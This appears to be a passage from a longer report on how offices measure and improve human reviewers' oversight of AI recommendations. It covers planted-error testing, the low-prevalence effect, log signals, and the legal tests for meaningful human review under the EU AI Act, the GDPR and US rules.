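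Some people also reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it forecast better than a person. They called this "algorithm aversion". Reviewers are especially exposed to it because their job is to look for the software's mistakes. An officer who finds an obvious error on Monday may dispute sound recommendations for the rest of the week.

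Aversion to algorithms is not universal. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Dietvorst and his colleagues also found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Small edits can therefore be a sign that a reviewer has grown comfortable with the software. An office that counts every edited draft as a challenge will overestimate how much its reviewers resist the software.

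Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, describes a preregistered study in *PNAS Nexus* by Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos that tested the effect of the label on professional reviewers. Education experts reviewed recommended grades for the same student work. The researchers told one group that the grades came from an AI and the other that they came from a human grader, and everything else was identical. When a grade was harsher than the expert would have given, experts who believed it came from an AI raised it by more. Parker reports that an "equity gap" was 22 percent larger in their group.

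That figure is a relative difference, so a gap of five marks under the human label would become 6.1 marks under the AI label. Parker's article is imprecise about what the gap measures. She also writes that the human in the loop fails to see what they should see, which is a stronger conclusion than the study's design supports. The experts who thought they were correcting an AI moved further from a harsh recommendation towards their own opinion, and their grades may have been fairer. The other group may have been too polite to a supposed colleague. Deciding which group did better would require grades from experts who had seen no recommendation.

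Because assignment was random and the work and recommended grades were the same, the extra correction came from the label. The experts' verdicts depended partly on who had supposedly written the recommendation, so they were not fully independent. A manager looking only at how often the experts changed a grade might have taken the AI-labelled group for the more independent reviewers.

The AI label made no significant difference in Pearson and colleagues' face experiment but increased reliance in the economic trust game. Whether the label raises or lowers reliance probably depends on the task and the reviewers, so an office cannot assume that its staff are either too trusting or too hostile.

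Parker suggests hiding the source of a recommendation until the reviewer has given her own judgment, but in most offices everybody knows the software wrote it. A housing office could have experienced officers write a random share of the recommendations in the same format. The office would tell reviewers that the queue contains recommendations from both officers and software, but label the source on only half of each kind. If reviewers reject labelled software recommendations more often than unlabelled ones, they are reacting to the label.

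## Testing reviewers with planted errors

A working office usually cannot calculate a catch rate, because it finds out about the wrong recommendations its officers reject but few of the wrong ones they confirm. Suppose the housing officer correctly rejects 18 recommendations in a month of 480 claims. Her record would look the same whether the software got 24 of those claims wrong, which would make her catch rate 75 percent, or 48, which would make it 38 percent.

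At a 5 percent error rate, an auditor looking for missed errors would have to spend 150 hours re-examining 600 claims to encounter 30 errors, and she would overlook some of them herself. A planted error is a wrong output that the office deliberately puts into the queue, so the office knows the right answer in advance. Thirty planted errors take reviewers seven and a half hours to check, plus the time needed to prepare them. The consultant Mark Neely, who writes in *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026) that "a review step that nobody has tested is a signature", recommends this test to executives who report human oversight as a safeguard.

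### Running a test from start to finish

The office first collects real errors from appeals, complaints, audits and successful challenges. Real errors are better than invented ones because software makes particular kinds of mistakes. But the collection contains only errors that somebody found, so the test measures only how often reviewers catch errors that a person can find.

To grade the planted errors by difficulty, five experienced officers first decide each claim without seeing the AI's recommendation. An error counts as easy to catch if all five decide the claim correctly, and hard if only two do. The test should include both easy and hard errors, and these five officers should not be tested on the same claims later.

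The office then copies each claim, changes the name, address and dates, and places the copy at a random point in the queue in the usual format. Officers should know that the office plants errors, but not when it does so or which claims are planted. If the programme were secret, they would find out sooner or later and have good reason to distrust the next one.

The software must intercept a planted case before a letter goes out or a payment changes, whatever the officer decides. A manager can check this first with a dummy claim in her own name. The office also has to keep planted cases out of its caseload figures and any data used to train the software.

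After the officer records her verdict, the office tells her that the claim was planted and shows her the error. It then calculates the catch rate for each type of error, as in this invented result for one officer.

| Planted error | Planted | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip counted twice | 10 | 9 | 90% | 60 to 98% |
| Partner's income left out | 10 | 6 | 60% | 31 to 83% |
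| Tenancy over, but no alert | 10 | 3 | 30% | 11 to 60% |
| All | 30 | 18 | 60% | 42 to 75% |

### What 30 or 59 plants can establish

The intervals in the table come from Wilson's formula, which works better than the textbook one for small samples. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of plants and *z* = 1.96, it is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

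If the officer's manager had claimed a catch rate of 80 percent, 18 out of 30 would be enough to reject the claim, because an officer with that rate would catch 18 or fewer in less than one test in a hundred. The figures for each type of error are much rougher. She is probably worse at noticing ended tenancies than duplicated payslips, but ten plants of each type are too few to show whether either differs from the type in between.

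The overall 60 percent also depends on the mix of planted errors. If ended tenancies make up 60 percent of the software's real errors and the other two types 20 percent each, her catch rate on live claims is nearer 48 percent. An office that reports one figure should weight it by how common each type is among real errors.

Showing that a reviewer misses almost nothing takes more planted errors. If her true miss rate were 5 percent, her chance of catching all *n* plants would be 0.95^*n*, which first drops below 5 percent at *n* = 59. Catching all 59 therefore supports a miss rate below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. If she misses one, she needs 93 plants to support the same claim. This test is hard to pass, since even a reviewer who misses only 2 percent of errors has just a 30 percent chance of catching all 59.

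All of these calculations treat each planted error as independent. When many officers see the same few planted errors, one unusually easy one can raise everyone's score, so the true uncertainty is larger than calculated.

### Why people miss rare errors

Reviewers are likely to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in simulated luggage X-rays. When the share of images with a tool fell from 50 to 1 percent, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to Chen and Howe (2016) in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It was more extreme in a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players looking for illegal items found 92 percent of those that appeared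 more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became far more reluctant to report one. Their signal detection criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.1), while their sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies found bigger shifts than large ones. The team could also get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ significantly from novices. The effect does not always appear. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices did not miss lesions more often when they were rare, perhaps because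 the task was easy.

The participants searched pictures, so nobody knows how strong the effect is among officers who read benefit claims. But some shift in criterion is reasonable in any kind of review. If a missed error does seven times as much harm as a false rejection, the best criterion for the independent reviewer described earlier rises from 0.40 to 1.06 when the software's error rate falls from 5 to 1 percent. Her catch rate then drops from 80 to 58 percent, even though she is just as skilled. An office that measured her catch rate when it bought the software should therefore measure it again each time the software improves.

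### False weapons in airport luggage

Many airports test their security screeners with a system called threat image projection. It adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1 to 4 percent of bags. When the screener presses a button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows her whether it was a projection. If it was, she examines the bag again without the false image; otherwise, staff search the bag.

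Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the planted images was associated with nearly one and a half times the odds of passing a covert test. Scores on planted images therefore give some indication of how well screeners detect real threats, but they overstate it. Screeners found only 79 percent of the items in the covert tests and a larger share of the planted ones.

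Judging individual reviewers takes many plants. Buser and colleagues calculated reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups, required an average of 125 plants per screener. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when the result has consequences for the person, which required 214 plants. A reliability of 0.9 required 481.

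A housing officer who reviews 24 claims a day, 3 percent of them with planted errors, would take almost 300 working days to see 214 planted errors. Forty officers together would see about 29 a day. If the airport figures are any guide, an office can measure its officers as a group within days but needs more than a year to rank them fairly.

Less is known about whether the false images make screeners better at finding real weapons. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with those that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But the system's performance data are classified, so outside researchers can do little to check such claims.

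### Whether planting also improves detection

If people miss errors because errors are rare, planting more of them might help. Wolfe and other researchers later tried seven remedies for this prevalence effect, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased detection. That remedy was to insert bursts in which half the pictures contained a target, and to tell people after each picture whether they had been right. People missed fewer targets in the surrounding pictures, where targets were rare, but they also raised more false alarms.

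Becker and colleagues scattered the extra targets through the task instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with a T, each followed by feedback, raised detection in the original displays about as much as a burst did. False alarms stayed below 2.2 percent.

The benefit did not carry over to other targets. In the second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every plant was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen planted most often, which may explain the result. Similarly, an office that plants only duplicated payslips may teach its officers to look for duplicated payslips. It should plant every important type of error, including some that the software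 rarely makes.

A fourth experiment tested whether plants improve detection even when people get no feedback about them. Detection rose from 68.7 to 74.4 percent overall, and the gain did not differ significantly with and without feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that plants work mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because a person who misses a plant and is never told has no reason to think errors are common.

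Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial makes the prevalence effect stronger, which seems to conflict with that advice. But most feedback in a low-prevalence task tells people that they were right to report nothing, which reminds them how rare targets are. Feedback on plants alone reminds them that errors exist, so an office should tell officers about the plants without also sending them a message for each correct confirmation.

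Chen and Howe had less success in a setting where the economics are closer to those of an office. Two people read every image in Australian breast screening, and Chen and Howe tested whether one reader with planted tumours would do better than two for the same workload. The planted tumours raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent. In the version with more realistic tumours, hits and false alarms both rose, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. Chen and Howe had hoped to move on to a clinical trial but advised against one. The experiments were small, with seven pairs of first readers in each, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

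The number of planted errors needed is also an obstacle. Becker and colleagues' first experiment raised the share of displays with a target from 10 to 25 percent. To go from an error rate of 5 percent to 25 percent, the housing office would need to add 267 claims with planted errors to every 1,000 real ones.

A smaller number of planted errors might still change how readily officers reject recommendations, but not always for the better. Take the reviewer whose software is wrong on 1 percent of claims. If the office adds 30 planted errors to every 1,000 claims, and she adjusts how readily she rejects to match the error rate she now sees, she will catch two more real errors and wrongly reject 29 more good recommendations. If a missed error does seven times as much harm as a false rejection, the change does more harm than good. Planting errors improves her decisions only if she had become more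 reluctant to reject than the real error rate justified, or if it makes her read more carefully. An office should plant errors to measure the catch rate, without counting on better decisions.

### What to watch between tests

The software's logs provide signals that take less effort to collect and are available all year. ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's audit guidance, tells organisations to log reviewers' decisions, including overrides and what the reviewer considered. It also suggests, as an option, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, which is close to planting errors.

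Time per case is useful mainly when it is very short. A run of ten-second confirmations is good evidence that the officer did not read the files, but a long time proves little, because she may have been on the telephone with the claim open. Checking whether her time rises with the length of the file is more informative. If she spends two minutes each on a student with one payslip and a driver with three years of accounts, she is probably not reading the accounts.

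The rejection rate becomes useful once the office knows the software's error rate from an audit. A reviewer cannot catch more errors than she rejects outputs, so

highest possible catch rate = rejection rate ÷ AI's error rate

If the software is wrong on 5 percent of claims and an officer rejects its output on 1 percent, she catches at most a fifth of the errors. The office should compare these rates over several hundred claims, since a single week may contain few errors. A high rejection rate is much weaker evidence of how many errors she catches, because she may be rejecting correct outputs.

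Identical wording in the reasons suggests that the officer is pasting them. She may still have read the file, because many claims depend on the same point and some offices supply standard phrases. Varied wording doesn't prove care either, now that a language model can write a different paragraph for each claim. The office learns more by checking whether each of twenty randomly chosen reasons mentions something in that claim's file that is relevant to the verdict.

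Officers will adapt to any signal that their managers turn into a target. If the office sets a minimum of five minutes per claim, some will leave each claim open that long. These signals are best used to decide where to plant errors or audit next.

### Noticing that the AI has got worse

An officer will have difficulty noticing a change in the software, as the physicians did in the heart-sound trial, where few reported that the AI was failing. Suppose an update raises the software's error rate from 5 to 10 percent. An independent reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors and rejects 5 percent of good outputs will go from about two rejections a day to three. Chance alone changes her daily count by more than that.

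Across forty officers and 960 claims, the same change raises rejections from 84 to 120 a day. The daily count ordinarily varies by about nine either way, so the office could see the change on the first day. Neely points out more generally that an organisation can monitor patterns across thousands of decisions that no individual reviewer could see.

However, rejections rise only if officers are still finding errors, so the office should also track what the software recommends, such as the share of refusals and the average award for each type of tenant, and have someone audit a small random sample. If refusals jump, the office knows where to look, but the cause may be a faulty update, a change in the rules or a change in who is applying.

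Planted errors help distinguish a change in the software from a change in the reviewers. If reviewers reject more outputs but catch the same share of planted errors, the software has probably got worse or the claims have become harder. If they catch a smaller share of planted errors while audits show the same error rate as before, the problem is more likely to be with the reviewers.

### When plants mislead or do harm

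Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images from an airport's system. About one planted image in six looked wrong because the weapon lay at an odd angle to the objects around it. These flaws made weapons easier to find, but without them the overall detection rate would have been only about one percentage point lower. Familiarity with the images may matter more. Scores at Buser and colleagues' airport rose over the four years, and the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to know the images. The office should retire planted errors after a few uses, and can ask officers at the end of a test to guess which claims were planted. If they guess better than chance, their scores may partly reflect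 recognition of the planted errors.

Planted errors can also falsely reassure reviewers about real cases. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who has only seen projected threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system says there was no projection. A benefits officer might similarly dismiss a suspicious claim as "just another test", so the office should tell her that a case was planted only after she has recorded her verdict.

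Easy plants were a bigger problem than flawed ones at the airport. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out simple bags, where a weapon has little to hide behind, the detection rate fell by about ten points. An easy set also can't distinguish good reviewers from mediocre ones when nearly everyone scores above 90 percent. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend a large library of items that represent what screeners have to find. At the housing desk, this means using the difficulty grades and replacing the plants that everybody catches.

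Test results can end up being used to punish staff. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores. Office reviewers who faced penalties would probably reject anything that might be a planted error. Penalties based on small tests would also fall on the wrong people. If all forty officers catch 80 percent of errors on average and each sees 30 planted errors, about one officer will catch 19 or fewer by chance. A score of 18 out of 30 is therefore strong evidence of a below-average catch rate if the office chose that officer before the test, but weak evidence if the officer was singled out for coming last out of forty. It is fairer to publish results for the whole desk, use individual results for private coaching, and repeat the test before doing anything that affects somebody's job.

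Planted errors also take time away from real cases. At 3 percent of the queue, they take each housing officer about eleven minutes a day, so forty officers together lose more than one person's daily review time. Officers may also review real cases more slowly when they expect planted errors. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, readers took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target when they expected planted targets, compared with 13.5 seconds otherwise. Some of that extra time may reflect the care that the office wants, but it still leaves officers less time for the rest of their caseload.

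An office can limit the burden of testing by planting errors for two weeks each quarter without announcing which weeks. Forty officers would together see about 290 planted errors, enough to estimate an 80 percent catch rate to within roughly five percentage points. Any boost to detection would probably fade between tests, since the effect of a short period of frequent errors wears off within a few dozen cases.

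## Judging whether a review meets legal requirements

An office can satisfy much of the European law on human review without measuring what share of errors its officers catch. The legal tests are whether reviewers can understand, question and override the software, and whether they have real influence on the decision. The law sets no caseload limit, no minimum time per case and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. Anyone judging an office's review process therefore has to decide what evidence would satisfy such general wording, and which rules already apply.

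### Who owes what under the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. At the housing desk, the provider is the software vendor and the deployer is the city. The oversight duties cover only high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already has to meet EU safety law, such as a medical device (Annex I), or because it is used in a sensitive area, such as hiring, education, credit or public services (Annex III).

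Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the vendor must design its system so that people can oversee it effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The vendor can build safeguards into the software or tell the city which ones to adopt. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act defines loosely as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a vendor can argue that some do not fit its product.

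The Act prescribes a particular checking procedure for only one kind of system, software that identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not bind police, migration, border or asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the city's own duties. The city must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell claimants that it uses the system on them. The Act does not define "support". Time to read the file seems the most obvious form of support, but Article 26 also leaves the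 city free to organise its own staff.

### When the duties start

None of these duties applies yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review explains, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in Annex I products start on 2 August 2028.

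The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the heavy burden of compliance partly to late technical standards. The European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline. The European Commission calls such standards voluntary but decisive for legal certainty, because they show companies what to do and authorities what to check. The amendment also weakened a duty that already applies to all AI systems. Employers must now take measures to support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff are sufficiently literate in it.

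The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* covers systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the new rules start. Even without such a change, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The housing office could have almost four more years, while a private employer that never significantly changes its hiring software might never have to comply.

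A vendor can also classify a system that falls under Annex III as not high-risk if its own assessment finds that the system poses no significant risk. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that a tool meant only to support a human decision may still determine that decision if the human defers to the tool. An auditor should ask for the vendor's written assessment. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, finds that few teams have an approved one.

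### One named bias

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias mentioned in the Act, although reviewers can also be averse to algorithms or look only for evidence that confirms a first impression. Laux and Ruschemeier call the decision to single it out somewhat arbitrary and find no explanation in the legislative history. They point out that this decision could encourage vendors to make reviewers too suspicious, for example by displaying doubts about the output, while the city and its tenants are harmed by false rejections.

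They also suggest a defence, which is that lawmakers may have been willing to tolerate human mistakes so long as decisions did not quietly pass to machines. Tolerating mistakes is easier to accept when an officer wrongly pays a claim than when a radiologist overrules software that has correctly found a cancer.

The Act places the awareness duty on the vendor, but the city controls the workload, training and targets. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the city's duty to provide training and support should extend to automation bias. This is a plausible reading of Article 26, although the article does not mention the bias. They also fear that vendors will only display a notice, which they argue should not be enough because Article 14 requires effective oversight. Skitka's second experiment supports them, since showing the word "Verify" beside every directive did not significantly reduce errors.

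### Why a breach is hard to prove

Suppose a tenant shows that an officer confirmed a wrong refusal. Of the two reviewers compared earlier, the independent one misses 20 percent of errors and the anchored one 60 percent. A single missed error is therefore only three times as likely to come from the anchored reviewer. If the officer missed six errors out of ten, the ratio becomes

(0.6 ÷ 0.2)⁶ × (0.4 ÷ 0.8)⁴ ≈ 46

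That is strong evidence that reviewers catch few errors, but showing that automation bias is the cause requires data on how reviewers perform without the AI's output, which a tenant cannot produce.

Laux and Ruschemeier reach a similar conclusion about single decisions. They think re-enacting a review as an experiment would usually cost too much, and expert testimony is more practical. A psychologist could examine what the vendor told reviewers about automation bias and check the time stamps for signs of inattention. The city's logs may then be the best evidence against it, but if it deletes them after six months, a tenant who complains later may have nothing for the expert to examine.

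Sometimes the parties cannot agree on the right answer. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier borrow, a vendor promises that its hiring software will select applicants from a minority group at a rate at least 80 percent of that for the most successful group. The software invites four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, though one more invitation to a woman would make the rates equal. A reviewer may still consider the list fair, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on such ratios. If she approves the list, nobody can tell from the numbers whether she deferred to the software or exercised her judgment.

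### "Meaningful" involvement under data protection law

European offices have had to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as refusing a benefit does. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

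A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs off on it. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in final form in 2018, human oversight has to be meaningful, not a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the software's result without actually influencing it, the decision is still solely automated. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam took this approach in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud, and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

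The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was insufficient.

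Laux and Ruschemeier take the judgment to mean that a decision can be automated even if the person responsible has the formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. An office could then comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR. Their reading is persuasive, but the case concerned a score that one company passed to another, and the court did not say how much checking by the bank would have been enough. A high rate of agreement between reviewers and software resembles the "almost all cases" in the judgment, but it can also occur when the software is accurate and the reviewers are attentive.

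The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits more automated decisions, subject to safeguards. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. In its long-standing guidance, the ICO asks for reviewers who take an active part, weigh the recommendation against all the available data and have the authority and competence to go against it. It also asks organisations to give reviewers the incentives and support to do so.

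European and British regulators largely agree on the authority and competence a reviewer needs, but are vaguer about workload. In a 2025 consultation on meaningful human intervention, the Dutch data protection authority mentioned that time pressure can affect the outcome. None of this guidance sets a maximum caseload or a minimum review time. An auditor has to infer the limit from the duty to consider the relevant data, which a reviewer cannot fulfil without time to open the documents.

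### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, and legal duties vary by sector and state. In April 2025, the White House budget office gave federal agencies a year to apply minimum practices, including human oversight, to AI with a high impact on rights or safety. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building rules for public agencies based on inventories, impact assessments and human review duties.

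Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care on medical grounds on behalf of a health insurer, and that person must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. A reviewer who signed a batch of denials at 1.2 seconds each would not meet this requirement.

The state's privacy regulations on automated decision-making took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply with the relevant duties. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. They do not require human review, but a business falls outside them if a person is sufficiently involved. That person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the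 decision.

Spatola argues in an opinion piece that American policy often addresses whether a human can technically intervene but not whether she is in a position to scrutinise anything. California's requirement that the reviewer analyse other information partly addresses this, because an auditor can check whether she opened it, but that check does not show whether she would notice an error.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

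Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a more precise test in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They assume that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They identify four things a person needs in order to do that, and an auditor can find evidence for each.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | What an auditor can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A real ability to change the outcome | Whether rejecting a dummy claim actually stops the letter |
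| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the case, the system and the available remedies | Documents opened, time spent on long and short files, training records |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | Rosters, breaks, night work, other tasks she does at the same time |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to prevent harm, with due regard to other interests | Bonus rules, appraisal forms, closure targets, overrides by group of claimant |

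Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a rejection that the organisation ignores by default. Self-control can fail through no fault of the reviewer, for example when a job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Breaking down overrides by group matters because a prejudiced reviewer can use power, knowledge and self-control to do harm.

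The Act covers these conditions unevenly. Its rules on overriding and stopping a system correspond to causal power and self-control. Its rules on understanding a system correspond to epistemic access, although Article 14 mentions only the system's output, not its input data. Because the Act regulates actions, Sterz and colleagues find little in it that directly corresponds to fitting intentions. Paying reviewers a bonus for agreeing with the software could therefore undermine a review without clearly breaching any particular provision of Article 14.

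The conditions are conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that linking them to particular working conditions will need more empirical research. They also do not say how much knowledge is "sufficient", and an office could argue about that indefinitely if it never checked whether its reviewers caught errors. The conditions are more useful for explaining why reviewers catch too few errors, and so for deciding what to fix, than as a substitute for measuring how many they catch.

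### An invented file with 98 percent agreement

Suppose an EU city uses software to assess rent-support claims and gives an auditor a file on how its officers review the results. Each officer reviews 300 claims a day, spending an average of 40 seconds on each. Officers see the software's answer first. They have to give reasons only when they reject it, and they agree with it 98 percent of the time. The city has no record of what share of the software's errors they catch.

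The officer reviews 300 claims a day at an average of 40 seconds each, which takes 200 minutes. If each of the six daily rejections takes ten minutes, 140 minutes remain for the other 294 claims, or about 29 seconds each. If the claims resemble those in the earlier examples, where a competent check took fifteen minutes, checking all 300 properly would take 75 hours.

Forty seconds can be enough for some kinds of review. The breast-screening readers in the CO-OPS trial took about 30 to 45 seconds per woman, but they were specialists looking at images. A benefits officer has to open a payslip, an application and a tenancy agreement.

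The agreement rate is little help in judging how well officers catch the software's errors until an audit measures how often the software is wrong. Officers who overrule the software on 2 percent of claims catch at most 40 percent of its errors if it is wrong on 5 percent of claims, but could catch all of them if it is wrong on 1 percent.

| Requirement | Result on this file | Further evidence to demand |
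|---|---|---|
| GDPR: meaningful involvement | Probably fails | Documents opened, and how often a rejection changes the outcome |
| Article 26: competence, training and authority | May pass on paper | Training content, test results, a rejected dummy claim |
| Article 26: necessary support | Probably fails | How the city chose 300 claims, and what happens to officers who fall behind |
| Article 26: logs | Passes if the city keeps them for six months | The raw time stamps, not only the average |
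| Article 14: ability to override | Passes if the reject button works | The vendor's instructions and the result of a rejection |
| Article 14: awareness of automation bias | May pass on paper | What officers saw, and whether it changed their checking |
| Article 14: effective oversight | Unproven | Unaided accuracy, the software's error rate and planted-error results |

The GDPR result is more urgent because the AI Act duties in the table do not yet apply. If officers are not opening the documents, the software is making the decisions. The city then needs a law that authorises automated refusals and protects claimants, or another exception that applies. If it has neither, adding a second signature will not make the refusals lawful.

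The file's other features are bad signs but not clear breaches. No rule here forbids showing the software's answer first, and the heart-sound trial gives little reason to assume that reversing the order would fix the review. The Act also doesn't expressly forbid requiring reasons only for rejections, though Sterz and colleagues warn that having to file a report can deter people from overriding a system. No explicit rule requires a catch rate either, but without one the city can't show that its oversight is effective.

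Of the four conditions, the file fails epistemic access unless the claims are very short. It also raises doubts about whether reviewers have fitting intentions, because confirming is so much easier than rejecting. It contains little evidence about causal power and none about self-control.

The city might answer with an organisation chart naming a qualified officer for each claim. The IAPP finds that companies often assume such a chart is enough evidence of human oversight. The chart shows who is formally responsible, but not whether they can do the work. The auditor should start with the time stamps and document logs, which already exist, and then have someone decide a random sample of claims blind. The probable failures in the table would need to be reassessed if officers turned out to catch most errors in 40 seconds, perhaps because the software already showed each payslip beside the figure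 it used.

### Whether oversight duties make matters worse

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argued in 2022 that duties of this kind can do harm. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the functions these policies give them. The policies then provide false assurance, so a government can adopt a poor system on the assumption that a person will catch its mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the blame shifts from the people who built or chose the system to the official who confirmed its output.

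In the invented file, the city can point to a trained officer with a reject button, and a tenant who complains will find that officer's name on the refusal. Yet according to Sterz and colleagues, someone who doesn't know enough about a case is not morally responsible for the outcome. If the city allows 40 seconds for work that takes fifteen minutes, the responsibility lies with whoever set the caseload. Sterz and colleagues caution that their definition is a moral one that courts need not share, so it may not protect an officer whose employer blames her.

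They still object to dismissing oversight altogether, and cite studies in which people identified a system's mistakes. Even the anchored reviewer in the earlier example caught 20 errors in 1,000 claims. But Green's argument can hold when reviewers catch some errors. If the promise of review persuades a city to adopt software it would otherwise have rejected, the errors the reviewer misses may outweigh the ones she catches.

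Green's alternative is institutional oversight. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would have stopped the city in the invented file, because it has no such evidence.

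Laux and Ruschemeier agree that testing each oversight scheme could be the gold standard, but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to find it too costly to require for every high-risk system. They suggest standards that refer to the current state of research, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies. A checklist would be cheaper, but the invented city could satisfy many of its items. Testing also seems inexpensive compared with running the software for years, since an office can have its own reviewers decide past claims before launch. The test would have to give them 40 seconds per claim and a full day's queue, because a catch rate from an unhurried trial would be as falsely reassuring as the chart.

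If the test fails and the city cannot hire more officers, Green's argument implies that it should not deploy the system. Tenants may then wait longer for decisions. The city could reduce the delay by using the software only for approvals, if national law allows it to automate them, and leaving possible refusals to officers who work from the documents. If 30 of the 300 claims were possible refusals, reading them at fifteen minutes each would take seven and a half hours, slightly more than one officer's working day. Some wrong approvals would go unnoticed, and the city would need to budget for them.
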